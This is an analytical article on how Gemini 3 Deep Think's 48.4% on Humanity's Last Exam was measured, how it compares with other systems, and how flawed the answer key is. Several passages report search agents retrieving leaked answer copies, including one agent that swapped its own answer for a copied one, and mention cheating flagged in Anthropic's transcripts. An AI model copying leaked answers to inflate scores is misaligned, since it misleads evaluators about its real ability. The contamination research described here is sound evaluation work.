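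Comparing scores from the same tester is fairer. The newer model added 8.9 points in Scale's tests, and Deep Think added 4.0 points in Google's, assuming Google tested both systems in the same way. These gains add up to more than the total of 10.9 points because Google got a lower score than Scale for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the newer model still accounts for about two thirds of their sum. With Scale's 46.44% as the only baseline for 3.1 Pro, the newer model's share would be about four fifths. The exact split is uncertain, but the newer model probably contributed more than Deep Think.

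Even without Deep Think, both Pro models reasoned at length before answering, since Google lists them at their "high" thinking level. The four points therefore measure only what Deep Think added to that reasoning. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions* describes 3.1 Pro at this level as a small version of Deep Think, so part of the newer model's seven-point gain could come from extra thinking that isn't labeled Deep Think.

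The DeepLearning.AI article *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro used about as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro on a collection of ten benchmarks, yet scored much higher, and concludes that the gains seem to come mainly from a better model. The similar token use makes a large hidden increase in thinking less likely, though 3.1 Pro could still have thought for longer on hard academic questions, because the count covers all ten benchmarks together.

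Deep Think helped less when the models could use tools. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4% and Deep Think scored 53.4%, a gain of 2.0 points, compared with 4.0 without tools. Running code may catch some of the same mistakes as extra reasoning. The difference is small, so it could also be due to chance.

Deep Think made little or no difference on some other tests. It scored 81.5% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that in safety testing on cybersecurity tasks, the model was no more capable with Deep Think than without it, even with a lot of computation, and did considerably worse once the testers accounted for Deep Think's cost.

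### The price on ARC-AGI-2

Google has not said what the HLE run cost, but a cost per task is public for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no academic knowledge, and their designers intend each rule to be unfamiliar, so that memorised solutions help little.

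The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified Deep Think's score. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Deep Think cost $13.62 per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.96, so Deep Think scored 7.5 points higher at about 14 times the price. The article recommends reserving Deep Think for the hardest problems.

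If Deep Think solved every puzzle that Gemini 3.1 Pro did, it also solved about a third of those that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. The same calculation for HLE, using Google's scores, gives only about 7%. The puzzles may suit Deep Think better because a solver can rule out some wrong rules by testing them on the example grids, whereas nothing in the hummingbird question shows whether a guess is right.

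At Gemini 3.1 Pro's price of $12 per million output tokens, $13.62 would pay for about 1.1 million tokens per puzzle, far more than the 64,000 that the model can write in one response. This would be consistent with a system that runs many lines of reasoning, though the benchmark also allows two attempts at each puzzle. The $13.62 figure may be an estimate. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, some costs are provisional, based on the price of Gemini 3 Pro, and the model concerned will be retested after its release. The note may apply to Deep Think, which had no public price per token at the time.

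The cost of the HLE run can't be reliably estimated by multiplying $13.62 by the exam's 2,500 questions, which gives about $34,000. A model that controls when it stops may use few tokens on a mythology question and many on an algebra question, and Google has not published token counts for either. The HLE run also followed different rules, with one final answer per question. Google ran the exam on its own system, so its expense depended on its hardware and electricity costs, which could be well below what an outside customer would pay.

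## How was the 48.4% measured, and could leaked answers have raised it?

Google ran HLE on its own system and has published only a few lines about how. Those lines are in Google DeepMind's methods document for the February results, which covers eight benchmarks in about two pages.

### The test conditions

The 48.4% is Deep Think's score on the full exam, including the 350 or so questions that need an image. Google DeepMind labels the HLE scores in its results table "full set, text + MM", where MM stands for multimodal. Published scores for models that can't read images cover only the text questions. For early models, full-exam and text-only scores differed little. Phan and colleagues measured o1 at 8.0% on the full exam and 7.8% on the text questions.

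Google used its default sampling settings. Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini 3 Pro* lists that model's defaults as a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. At a temperature of 1.0, the model picks each next word at random according to the probabilities it has assigned. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely words, which together make up 95% of the probability. Deep Think probably ran with similar values, whereas Scale uses a temperature of zero where it can. With Google's settings, Deep Think could answer the same question differently on a second run, so its score would change a little.

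Google averages several runs for what it calls "smaller benchmarks". It ran the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad four times, and the theory papers of the physics and chemistry olympiads eight times each. It doesn't say how many times it ran HLE. HLE is large, with 2,500 questions, so the 48.4% probably comes from a single run.

Google also doesn't say who or what judged the HLE answers. Independent experts marked the mathematics olympiad, and Gemini marked the physics and chemistry olympiads and the condensed matter problems. For HLE, Google may have followed the benchmark makers' standard procedure, which uses o3-mini, or it may have used Gemini. The choice could matter, because about 1,290 of Deep Think's answers earned no credit. A judge that wrongly accepted one in fifty of those would have added 26 correct answers to the score, or about one percentage point.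 There is no sign that Google's marking was lenient, though. Google measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.4%, two points lower than Scale did with o3-mini as the judge.

### One answer, many attempts

Under pass@1, Deep Think can explore many lines of reasoning in a single attempt, as long as it gives only one final answer. It has to choose that answer without seeing the answer key.

Under pass@8, the model doesn't have to choose which of its eight answers to submit, because a question counts as correct if any of them is right. In the toy exam of 100 questions, the model got 46 right with one attempt and 51 when it submitted the most common of five answers. Under pass@5 it would score 70, the same as with a perfect checker, because grading all five answers against the key would find any right one among them.

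Pass@1 rules out that kind of inflation, but models can still use different amounts of computation. If a researcher ran Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on every question and submitted the most common answer, other researchers would expect the report to mention the voting. Deep Think may do something comparable within a single request, and Google can call the result pass@1 because it offers the whole process as one system. That is reasonable for subscribers, who also get one answer, but less helpful for comparing the underlying models.

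### The margin of error

Statisticians usually treat the questions in an exam as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. The standard error of the 48.4%, which is the typical size of its chance error, is then:

√(0.484 × 0.516 / 2,500) ≈ 0.010

The standard error is 1.0 percentage point, or 25 questions. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 46.4% to 50.4%, or from 1,161 to 1,259 correct answers. Scale Labs publishes margins of the same size for its own tests, such as 46.44% ± 1.96 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

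Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. If Google gave Deep Think the same 2,500 questions again, the score would usually change by less, because many of the results would almost certainly be the same. The toy exam gives a rough estimate. Its model is always right on 30% of the questions and always wrong on 25%, so chance affects only the other 45%. With that mix on 2,500 questions, the standard deviation between single-attempt runs would be about 0.6 points.

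Scale Labs counts one model as better than another only if their 95% intervals don't overlap, which at this level requires a gap of about 3.9 points. By that rule, Deep Think narrowly beats the 44.4% that Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the 46.44% that Scale measured. The rule is stricter than an ordinary test of two independent scores, which would require a gap of about 2.8 points. A question-by-question comparison could probably detect even smaller differences, since both systems answered the same questions, but Google's document gives only the totals, so that comparison can't be made from it.

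The interval covers only chance, not errors in the answer key, mistakes by the judge, leaked answers, or differences in how testers set up the exam. Setup differences alone can change a score by more than the interval. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Humanity's Last Exam*, from the AI evaluation company LayerLens, gives a third score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40.6%, in addition to those from Google and Scale. LayerLens barely describes its setup, so its figure deserves little weight, but the three scores span almost six points.

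A developer could also run an exam several times and publish the best result. Nothing suggests that Google did this, and the effect would be small. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, the best of five would average about 0.7 points above a typical run.

### No independent run

An outside test would settle some of these doubts, but nobody appears to have published one of the February version of Deep Think on HLE. In late November 2026, Scale Labs listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the model underlying Deep Think, but had no entry at 48.4%. The summary in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a results page from a company that runs its own tests, doesn't mention Deep Think. The lack of outside results is probably due in part to restricted API access at launch.

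The ARC Prize Foundation verified Deep Think's ARC-AGI-2 result, so that result has better support than the HLE score. The puzzles also came from what Google DeepMind calls the "semi-private" set, so they were much less likely than HLE's public questions to have been in Deep Think's training data.

### Answers found by searching

Leaked answers can reach a model through its training data, if that data includes the test questions, or during the test itself. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the first training data contamination and the second solution contamination. Solution contamination can happen even when the test is newer than the model.

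Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured the second kind on HLE in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). In May and June 2025, they gave all 2,500 questions to three search-based agents from Perplexity and logged every web source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of HLE from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened on 84 questions (3.36%) for the agent Sonar Pro, and at almost the same rate for the other two.

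Users need permission to open the official copy of HLE on Hugging Face, but other people had uploaded open copies. In one of the logs, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in an open copy, and submitted the copy's answer.

Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was more than 20 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues retested the models on them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added about 13 correct answers out of 2,500 questions, or half a point on the total score.

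Leaked answers may also have come from sites other than Hugging Face. Scores were lower when the researchers limited the search to pages from before the exam's release, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research. Newer pages could include papers and blog posts that quote the questions, but also new research that a solver may fairly use. Perplexity's date filter is unreliable for pages that don't record a date.

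In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also looked at the rest of the web. They tested the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions, including 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE, and had a language model check whether the pages the agent retrieved contained the answer. They report that contamination inflated scores on the HLE questions by up to 4%.

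That estimate is probably too high. The agent got 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 where the researchers detected no contamination, which is presumably where the 4% comes from. But it retrieved an explicit answer on only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can account for two points at most. For most of the other questions flagged as contaminated, the only evidence of contamination was a suspicious web address in the search results. With so few questions, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

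Google's search agents can find leaked answers too. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, an older medical test that many websites reproduce, it visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. However, Han and colleagues reported that agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

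For the HLE run with tools, which scored 53.4%, Google used a blocklist to keep certain websites out of the search results. The only example Google DeepMind gives is huggingface.com. The datasets are at huggingface.co, which the list presumably also covers. If so, it would have stopped the leak that Han and colleagues measured. Google has not disclosed the other entries, or whether anyone checked the logs for answers that got through. Han and colleagues recommend using several filters, searching the retrieved pages for the text of exam questions, and publishing the details of both.

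Deep Think had no search tool in the run that scored 48.4%, so it could not have raised its score by looking up answers during the exam.

### Answers learned in training

A model without tools can still repeat an answer it memorised in training. HLE's questions and answers had been public for about a year when Google announced the score.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, the month the exam was released. Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to its own model card. If the same cutoff applied to all the training data for the February 2026 version of Deep Think, there were at most a few weeks in which the exam questions could have entered that data.

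However, a cutoff date usually describes a model's general knowledge, and developers can add newer material in later stages of training. Google (2026) says in a summary of its training data that it may update its models after the cutoff. It is also unclear when Google collected the problems it used for reinforcement learning. HLE questions would suit reinforcement learning well because each has a short answer that a computer can check.

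Google DeepMind lists crawled web pages and freely downloadable datasets among the training data for Gemini 3 Pro. It also lists filters for duplicates, low quality and harmful content, but none for benchmark questions. Google may well use one without mentioning it there. HLE includes a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and drop any document containing it. But Han and colleagues found copies of the exam with the string removed, which a filter relying on it would miss.

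A held-out set can reveal memorisation. A model should do about equally well on public and private questions of the same difficulty, unless it has already seen the public ones. Suppose it has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the public questions and can solve a share *s* of questions it has never seen. Its score on the private set is *s*, and its score on the public set is:

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

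Several combinations would produce a public score of 48.4%:

| Public answers memorised | Score on private questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.4% | 0 points |
| 2% | 47.3% | 1.1 points |
| 5% | 45.7% | 2.7 points |
| 10% | 42.7% | 5.7 points |
| 14% | 40.0% | 8.4 points |

Comparing scores on the public and private sets can reveal only fairly large leaks. If the private set had 500 questions, the gap would have to exceed about 4.8 points to stand out from chance at the 95% level. The test would very probably detect a model that had memorised 14% of the answers, but would often miss one that had memorised 5%. It would also miss training on thousands of new problems written to resemble HLE, which could raise a model's score on both sets equally.

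Researchers have used fresh questions this way before. Han and colleagues cite GSM1k, a set of newly written school arithmetic problems, as evidence of contamination in a wide range of models.

HLE's makers have two private question sets they could use for such a test, the original and one that Phan and colleagues say came from thousands of late submissions. But Scale Labs states on its leaderboard page that it does not report any results on the private set. The same statement appeared in a version of the page last updated in August 2025 and was still there in late November 2026.

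In September 2026 the makers also moved some of the harder held-out questions into HLE-Rolling, the version of the exam they keep updating. Those questions no longer work as a secret test once researchers can download them. The questions left in the private set may be easier on average than the public ones, which would make a comparison between the two sets harder to interpret.

Memorisation could therefore have raised the 48.4%, and no published result shows by how much. The model can't have memorised the entire answer key, because it would then have scored close to 100%. Google's models also improved on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whose questions are not public, from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Google's comparison of the two. This makes it plausible that much of the newer model's gain on HLE is real too, though abstract puzzles can't show whether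 a model has memorised HLE answers. Any memorised answers would probably have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro with or without Deep Think, so they would mostly have raised the base model's 44.4% and not the four points that Deep Think added.

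## Was it the highest score at the time?

Deep Think's 48.4% was by a wide margin the highest published score on the full exam among systems that answered without tools. Several systems using web search and code had already scored higher, the first two months earlier.

### Google's comparison

Google compared Deep Think with three models, each at a high or maximum reasoning setting. Google DeepMind gives these scores on its product page:

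| System | No tools | With search and code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34.5% | 45.5% |

Google measured both Deep Think scores itself. According to Google DeepMind's methods document, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5% comes from Scale's leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro's 45.8% with tools is presumably Google's own measurement, since Scale tests models without tools. If so, seven of the eight scores come from the company that built the model.

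OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives the same two figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, both at "xhigh", the maximum reasoning effort. In an outside test, Artificial Analysis measured a lower score of 31.4%, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. He labels that version "high", so a lower reasoning effort may explain some of the three-point difference.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally reported a with-tools score of 53.1%. Anthropic lowered this to 53.0% on 17 February, five days after Google's announcement, because an improved check had flagged three more cases of cheating. Google's product page still lists 53.1%.

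### Could chance explain the leads?

The standard error of a single score is about one point. For the difference between two scores, the squared errors add up. Without tools, the standard error of Deep Think's lead over Opus 4.6 is:

√(0.484 × 0.516 / 2,500 + 0.400 × 0.600 / 2,500) ≈ 0.014

The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.7 points. Deep Think led by 8.4 points (210 questions), or about six standard errors, so chance does not explain the lead.

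With tools, Deep Think led Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points, and the margin of error on that difference was about 2.8 points. The lead amounts to seven or eight more correct answers, or ten after Anthropic's correction, and is no evidence of a real difference between the two systems.

These margins treat the two runs as independent samples. Comparing them question by question would give a smaller margin, which would strengthen the case based on the no-tools scores.

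Comparing the two systems question by question would almost certainly not make the with-tools lead statistically significant. Only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong matter in such a comparison. A lead of seven or eight questions would be significant only if there were fewer than about 15 such questions in the whole exam. Two systems from different companies, each failing nearly half of the exam, would surely differ on far more. If they differed on 500, the margin of error would still be about 1.8 points.

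### Differences in the tests

Chance is only one way to get a misleading gap, because Google and Anthropic did not run the exam in the same way.

Opus 4.6 may be able to score higher than 40.0% without tools. Google's table labels the model "Thinking (Max)", but in describing its HLE runs, Anthropic mentions maximum effort only for the one with tools. For the run without tools, it mentions only adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how long it reasons to the difficulty of the task. More effort might have raised the score, though probably not by eight points.

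Anthropic also used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge model, and Google may have used a different one. Marking alone is unlikely to explain Deep Think's lead without tools. For it to do so, assuming Google's marking was right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have had to reject about 210 correct answers from Opus 4.6, or one in seven of the 1,500 it marked wrong. The lead is also larger than the gap of almost six points between the highest and lowest of three testers' scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

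Memorised answers could have helped either system. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on public web data up to May 2025, four months past the stated cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro. Going by those dates, which are only a rough guide, Opus 4.6 had more opportunity to memorise exam answers than Deep Think.

The companies in the comparison did not limit their models to the same amount of computation, and a table of percentages doesn't show how much each model used. Figures for other models show how much that amount can vary. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the average number of tokens each model wrote per text question. Kimi K2.5 wrote about 24,000 and scored 31.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 13,000 and scored 38.4%, so more tokens clearly don't guarantee a better score.

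The runs with tools differed in more ways. Anthropic let Opus 4.6 search the web, open pages, run code and use up to three million tokens. Every 50,000 tokens, a summary of its earlier work replaced the full text. Google has not published a token limit for Deep Think.

Both companies blocked some websites. Anthropic published its full blocklist and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check every transcript for signs that the model had found exam answers online. People then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. Google has published neither its full blocklist nor any such review. The lead was fewer than ten questions, so a few undetected leaks could have changed which model scored higher.

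### Systems missing from the table

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Deep Think was GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 36.6% without tools and 50.0% with them.

Google compared Deep Think only with the cheaper model. Against GPT-5.2 Pro, Deep Think's lead without tools shrinks from 13.9 points to 11.8, which is still very large. Its lead with tools shrinks from 7.9 points to 3.4, only slightly above the margin for chance. Google may have left out GPT-5.2 Pro because OpenAI published its results on only some benchmarks, so its column would have had gaps.

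Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists many systems that Google left out. Zoom, the video-call company, is not neutral, because it has its own entry on the list. But the list gives dates and links to each developer's report, and it separates scores on the full exam from scores on the 2,158 questions without images. The table below combines the list with the developers' own announcements and covers the systems most relevant to the record, all from before 12 February 2026.

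| System | Date | Questions | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Heavy | 9 July 2025 | Full set | Not given | 44.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 9 July 2025 | Text only | Not given | 50.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (heavy mode) | 6 November 2025 | Text only | Not given | 51.0% |
| Sup AI | 10 December 2025 | Sample of 1,369 | Not given | 52.15% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Full set | 36.6% | 50.0% |
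| Zoom Federated AI | 29 December 2025 | Full set | Not given | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking (heavy mode) | January 2026 | Probably text only | 36.5% | 58.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Full set | 30.1% | 50.2% |
| Poetiq | 10 February 2026 | Full set | Not given | 55.0% |

GPT-5.2 Pro, Zoom's system, Kimi K2.5, Poetiq and Claude Opus 4.6 had all scored above 48.4% on the full exam before Google's announcement. All five used tools.

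#### Text-only scores

Text-only scores tend to be higher than scores on the full exam, because models do worse on questions with images. With tools, *Kimi K2.5* reports 51.8% on the text questions and 39.8% on the rest, which makes 50.2% overall. Zoom's system scored 55.2% on the text questions and 53.0% on the full exam. Leaving out the image questions raised both scores by about two points.

The gap was much larger for Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's Grok 4 that runs several agents on the same problem. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) called it the first model to score 50% on the exam. That claim is based on a score of 50.7% on the text questions alone, and a chart on the same page says the text-only results were obtained with Python and internet tools. On the full set it scored 44.4%, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. If both scores came from the same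 run, Grok 4 Heavy got about 1,094 text questions right but only 16 of the 342 with images. Either it was very poor at reading images or, perhaps more likely, xAI ran the two tests separately.

The highest score in the table belongs to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond Its Limits* describes the model's heavy mode as an alternative to running more attempts in parallel. The model works in several rounds and carries the main lessons from each into the next, so it can concentrate on what is still uncertain. This raised the with-tools score from 55.8% to 58.3% with about the same number of tokens. The ordinary mode scored 49.8%.

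Alibaba doesn't say clearly which questions the 58.3% covers. Zoom lists the ordinary mode's 49.8% as text-only, so the heavy mode's score probably is too. If so, the model answered about 1,258 questions correctly, which would be 50.3% of the full exam even if it failed every question with an image. With tools, then, it too had very likely passed 48.4%. To match Deep Think's 53.4%, it would have needed to answer about 77 of the 342 image questions correctly, or 23%.

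#### Systems that combine models

Some of the highest scores came from companies that built software around other companies' models. Huang (2025), Zoom's chief technology officer, reported in *Zoom AI* that Zoom's system scored 53.0% on the full set by combining GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro. An earlier version that used GPT-5 instead had reached 48.1%. With tools, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored about 45.5% alone, so combining them added more than seven points. Huang called the method "explore–verify–federate" but gave few details.

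Sup AI (2025) sent each question to several models and weighted their answers by confidence and by how much the models agreed. If confidence was low, the system tried again. The company tested only 1,369 questions, which it said it chose at random, and reported a score of 52.15%, plus or minus 2.65 points. It published its code and its results for each question, so other researchers can check this score more easily than Google's.

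Sup AI also tested single models with web search and retries. Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.7%, close to Google's 45.8%, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 29.6%, compared with the 43.2% Anthropic reported with tools. Sup AI had a commercial interest in low scores for single models, and its test covered only part of the exam. Still, the gap of almost 14 points for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that a with-tools score depends heavily on the tools and the software that runs them.

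Poetiq, a small startup, announced 55.0% two days before Google's post. Its co-founder Ian Fischer described the approach in an interview summarised in The Indie Feed's *The Age of AI* (2026). Poetiq has an AI system write code and prompts that direct existing models, rather than training a large model of its own, and it spent less than $100,000 optimising the version that took the exam. This is the company's own account. Zoom found no mention of a filter against leaked answers but warns that Poetiq may have used one without saying so.

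If Poetiq's score of 55.0% is sound, Deep Think, at 53.4%, did not hold the with-tools record on the day of its release. The differences between Deep Think's score and those of Poetiq, Opus 4.6 and Zoom's system are within the margin for chance, so the four were effectively tied. Deep Think had the highest full-set score reported for a single company's own model, but it led Opus 4.6 by less than half a point.

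### What kind of record it was

Deep Think's 48.4% was the highest published score without tools at the time, 7.4 points above the previous best, 41.0% from the December version of Deep Think. Opus 4.6 came next at 40.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, all between 36% and 38%. Qwen's 36.5% may cover only the text questions, but it is far too low to affect which score was highest.

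On 12 February 2026, Deep Think's score, measured by Google, was the highest published for a system working without tools on the full 2,500-question exam. Unpublished results could be higher, and several developers gave no score without tools. Zoom, for example, never reported a score for its combination of models without search.

Live Science left out these conditions when it called 48.4% "the highest score achieved so far". Google's own table lists a score of 53.4% for the same system with tools. Live Science also wrote that Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 a week after "failing to reach 50%" on HLE, but Google announced both results on the same day.

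Other claims from the same months were just as imprecise. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6*, published with the model's release a week before Google's announcement, said that the model "leads all other frontier models" on the exam. That was defensible for single models on the full set with tools, but without tools the December version of Deep Think scored one point higher. VentureBeat's headline *Qwen3-Max Thinking beats Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam* is also true only with tools, since Qwen's heavy mode scored one point less than Gemini 3 Pro without them.

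## What is the highest attainable score, and what do human experts get?

A perfect solver would probably score well below 100% on HLE, because some of the official answers are wrong. The makers' audit implies a limit of about 85%, and a later check by researchers at Alibaba suggests it could be lower. Live Science wrote that human experts score "around 90%" in their own fields, but nobody appears to have published a measurement.

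### How wrong answers got into the key

The question writers also supplied the official answers. Phan and colleagues explain that reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The reviewers concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines. Fully checking 13,000 questions, many of them from narrow specialities, would have taken an enormous amount of expert time, but without full checking, a well-written question with a wrong answer could get through.

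The model screening made this problem worse. A question normally passed if the models' answers differed from the author's, so a question with a wrong author's answer passed even when the models answered it correctly.

Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the 70,000 logged attempts, or about 2,100 questions, had a wrong official answer and that nearly all of these passed the screening. The other 10,900 of the 13,000 questions that passed would have come from the 67,900 attempts with correct answers, a pass rate of about 16%. Wrong answers would then make up about 16% of the questions that passed, even though only 3% of the attempts had them.

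The 3% is invented, and nobody knows the real rate. The screening would also have removed some questions with wrong answers. If an author and a model made the same mistake, their answers matched, and the website would usually have rejected the question.

The screening also left in easy questions whose listed answers were wrong. It removed most easy questions with correct listed answers, since the models could solve them.

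### The makers' audits

Before releasing Humanity's Last Exam, the organizers carried out two audits, each on 200 questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that they recruited students from leading US universities to solve the questions in full. When a student reported an error, the organizers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed.

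The makers used the first audit to find common types of bad question, such as those that were actually open-ended or relied on rounded numbers. They also looked at question writers whose submissions reviewers had often rejected. They removed or revised similar questions across the exam, then audited a new sample of 200. Their final estimate of the expert disagreement rate, the share of questions on which reviewers reject the official answer, was 15.4%, which would be 385 questions on the full exam.

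With a sample of 200, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 10% to 20%. The students may also have missed mistakes that only a specialist would notice. But the makers used the audits to improve the exam and later paid the public to report errors, so the final version may have fewer flaws than the sample did.

The *Nature* paper describes 15.4% as in line with other well-known machine learning benchmarks, but that figure is more than twice the 6.49% that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU.

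### The dispute over biology and chemistry

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientific research, published an audit of HLE's biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, based on published research. FutureHouse combined AI-backed analysis with human review and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

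Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the exam, or 450 questions. If the 29% applied to all of them, about 130 answers, or 5% of the whole exam, would be wrong or misleading. That would be a serious problem for comparing models on biology but a smaller one for the total score.

The exam's makers responded with a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which several experts examined each question and the question's writer could answer their objections. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if they had counted a question as flawed whenever any expert objected, which they note is close to FutureHouse's result. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the official answer.

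Arithmetic supports their point about lone objectors. If three good reviewers work independently and each wrongly rejects a correct answer 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of them rejects it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A rule that counts every objection as an error would therefore flag about one in seven answers in a perfect answer key.

The makers also argued that outside reviewers had misunderstood some questions. Certain multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible listed option, but some reviewers looked for a published source that supported an answer on its own. Other questions come from contributors' hands-on experiments, so a literature search may not confirm a correct answer.

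This last argument is a weaker defence of the exam. If only one laboratory has seen a result, outsiders can't tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong. Letting authors reply also has a drawback, because they had a personal interest in defending questions that had earned them co-authorship and perhaps a prize. The true error rate in these subjects could therefore be above 18%, though FutureHouse's 29% is probably too high.

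### A check of all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire exam in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with Gemini, so they had an interest in how the exam ranks models.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its official answer and the author's written solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers looked more closely when there was unusual disagreement. Alibaba's own experts then made the final decision. They accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive reason to think both the wording and the answer were sound.

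In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable. AI models generated further corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals. They tried to keep what each question was meant to test.

| Outcome | Questions | Share of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

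Many of the revisions concern the author's written solution, which doesn't affect the score, and "uncertain" often means that the reviewers couldn't settle the matter. The 73% is therefore not the share of official answers that are wrong. The reviewers made corrections only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could check the results reliably. A humanities question could end up in the uncertain group because nobody on the project had the right expertise.

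The share of questions with revisions that affect scoring can be worked out from the models' results. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions, averaging five runs for each, and their main results table lists seven of them. After the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points on the whole text-only exam and 29.94 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, so those questions must make up about 7.78 / 29.94, or 26%, of the text-only exam. The same calculation also gives about 26% for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1.

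At 26%, that would be about 560 questions, a much larger share than the makers' 15.4%. The 26% doesn't count only wrong answers, because some of these questions had a correct official answer and needed only their notation fixed. In computer science, for example, 95% of the flaws found in question wording were formatting problems.

#### A clear error and a debatable one

One of the corrected mathematics questions asks for the dimension of a space in algebraic geometry, written H⁰(ℙⁿ, Ω¹(2)). The problem comes down to counting. Take *n* + 1 variables, *x*₀ to *x*ₙ, and look for *n* + 1 linear expressions in them, *L*₀ to *L*ₙ, such that:

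*x*₀*L*₀ + *x*₁*L*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*L*ₙ = 0

The linear expressions have (*n* + 1)² coefficients between them. The left-hand side is a quadratic polynomial with (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 coefficients, all of which must be zero, and these conditions are independent. The dimension is the difference:

(*n* + 1)² − (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

For *n* = 2 this gives 9 − 6 = 3. The original official formula gave different results for small values of *n*, so it was wrong.

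A corrected computer science question is more debatable. It is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a small draft model propose the next word. The larger target model accepts that word with a probability of 1 or the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it, whichever is smaller. The question is what acceptance rate to expect if the same model is both draft and target.

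In theory the ratio is always 1, so Zhai and colleagues changed the official answer to exactly 1. The question's author had said it would be less than 1 because the two parts use different routines on the graphics chip, which produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues regard this as engineering noise that has no place in a theoretical question. But an engineer who ran the test could well see the effect the author described, and a reasonable reviewer might have kept the original answer.

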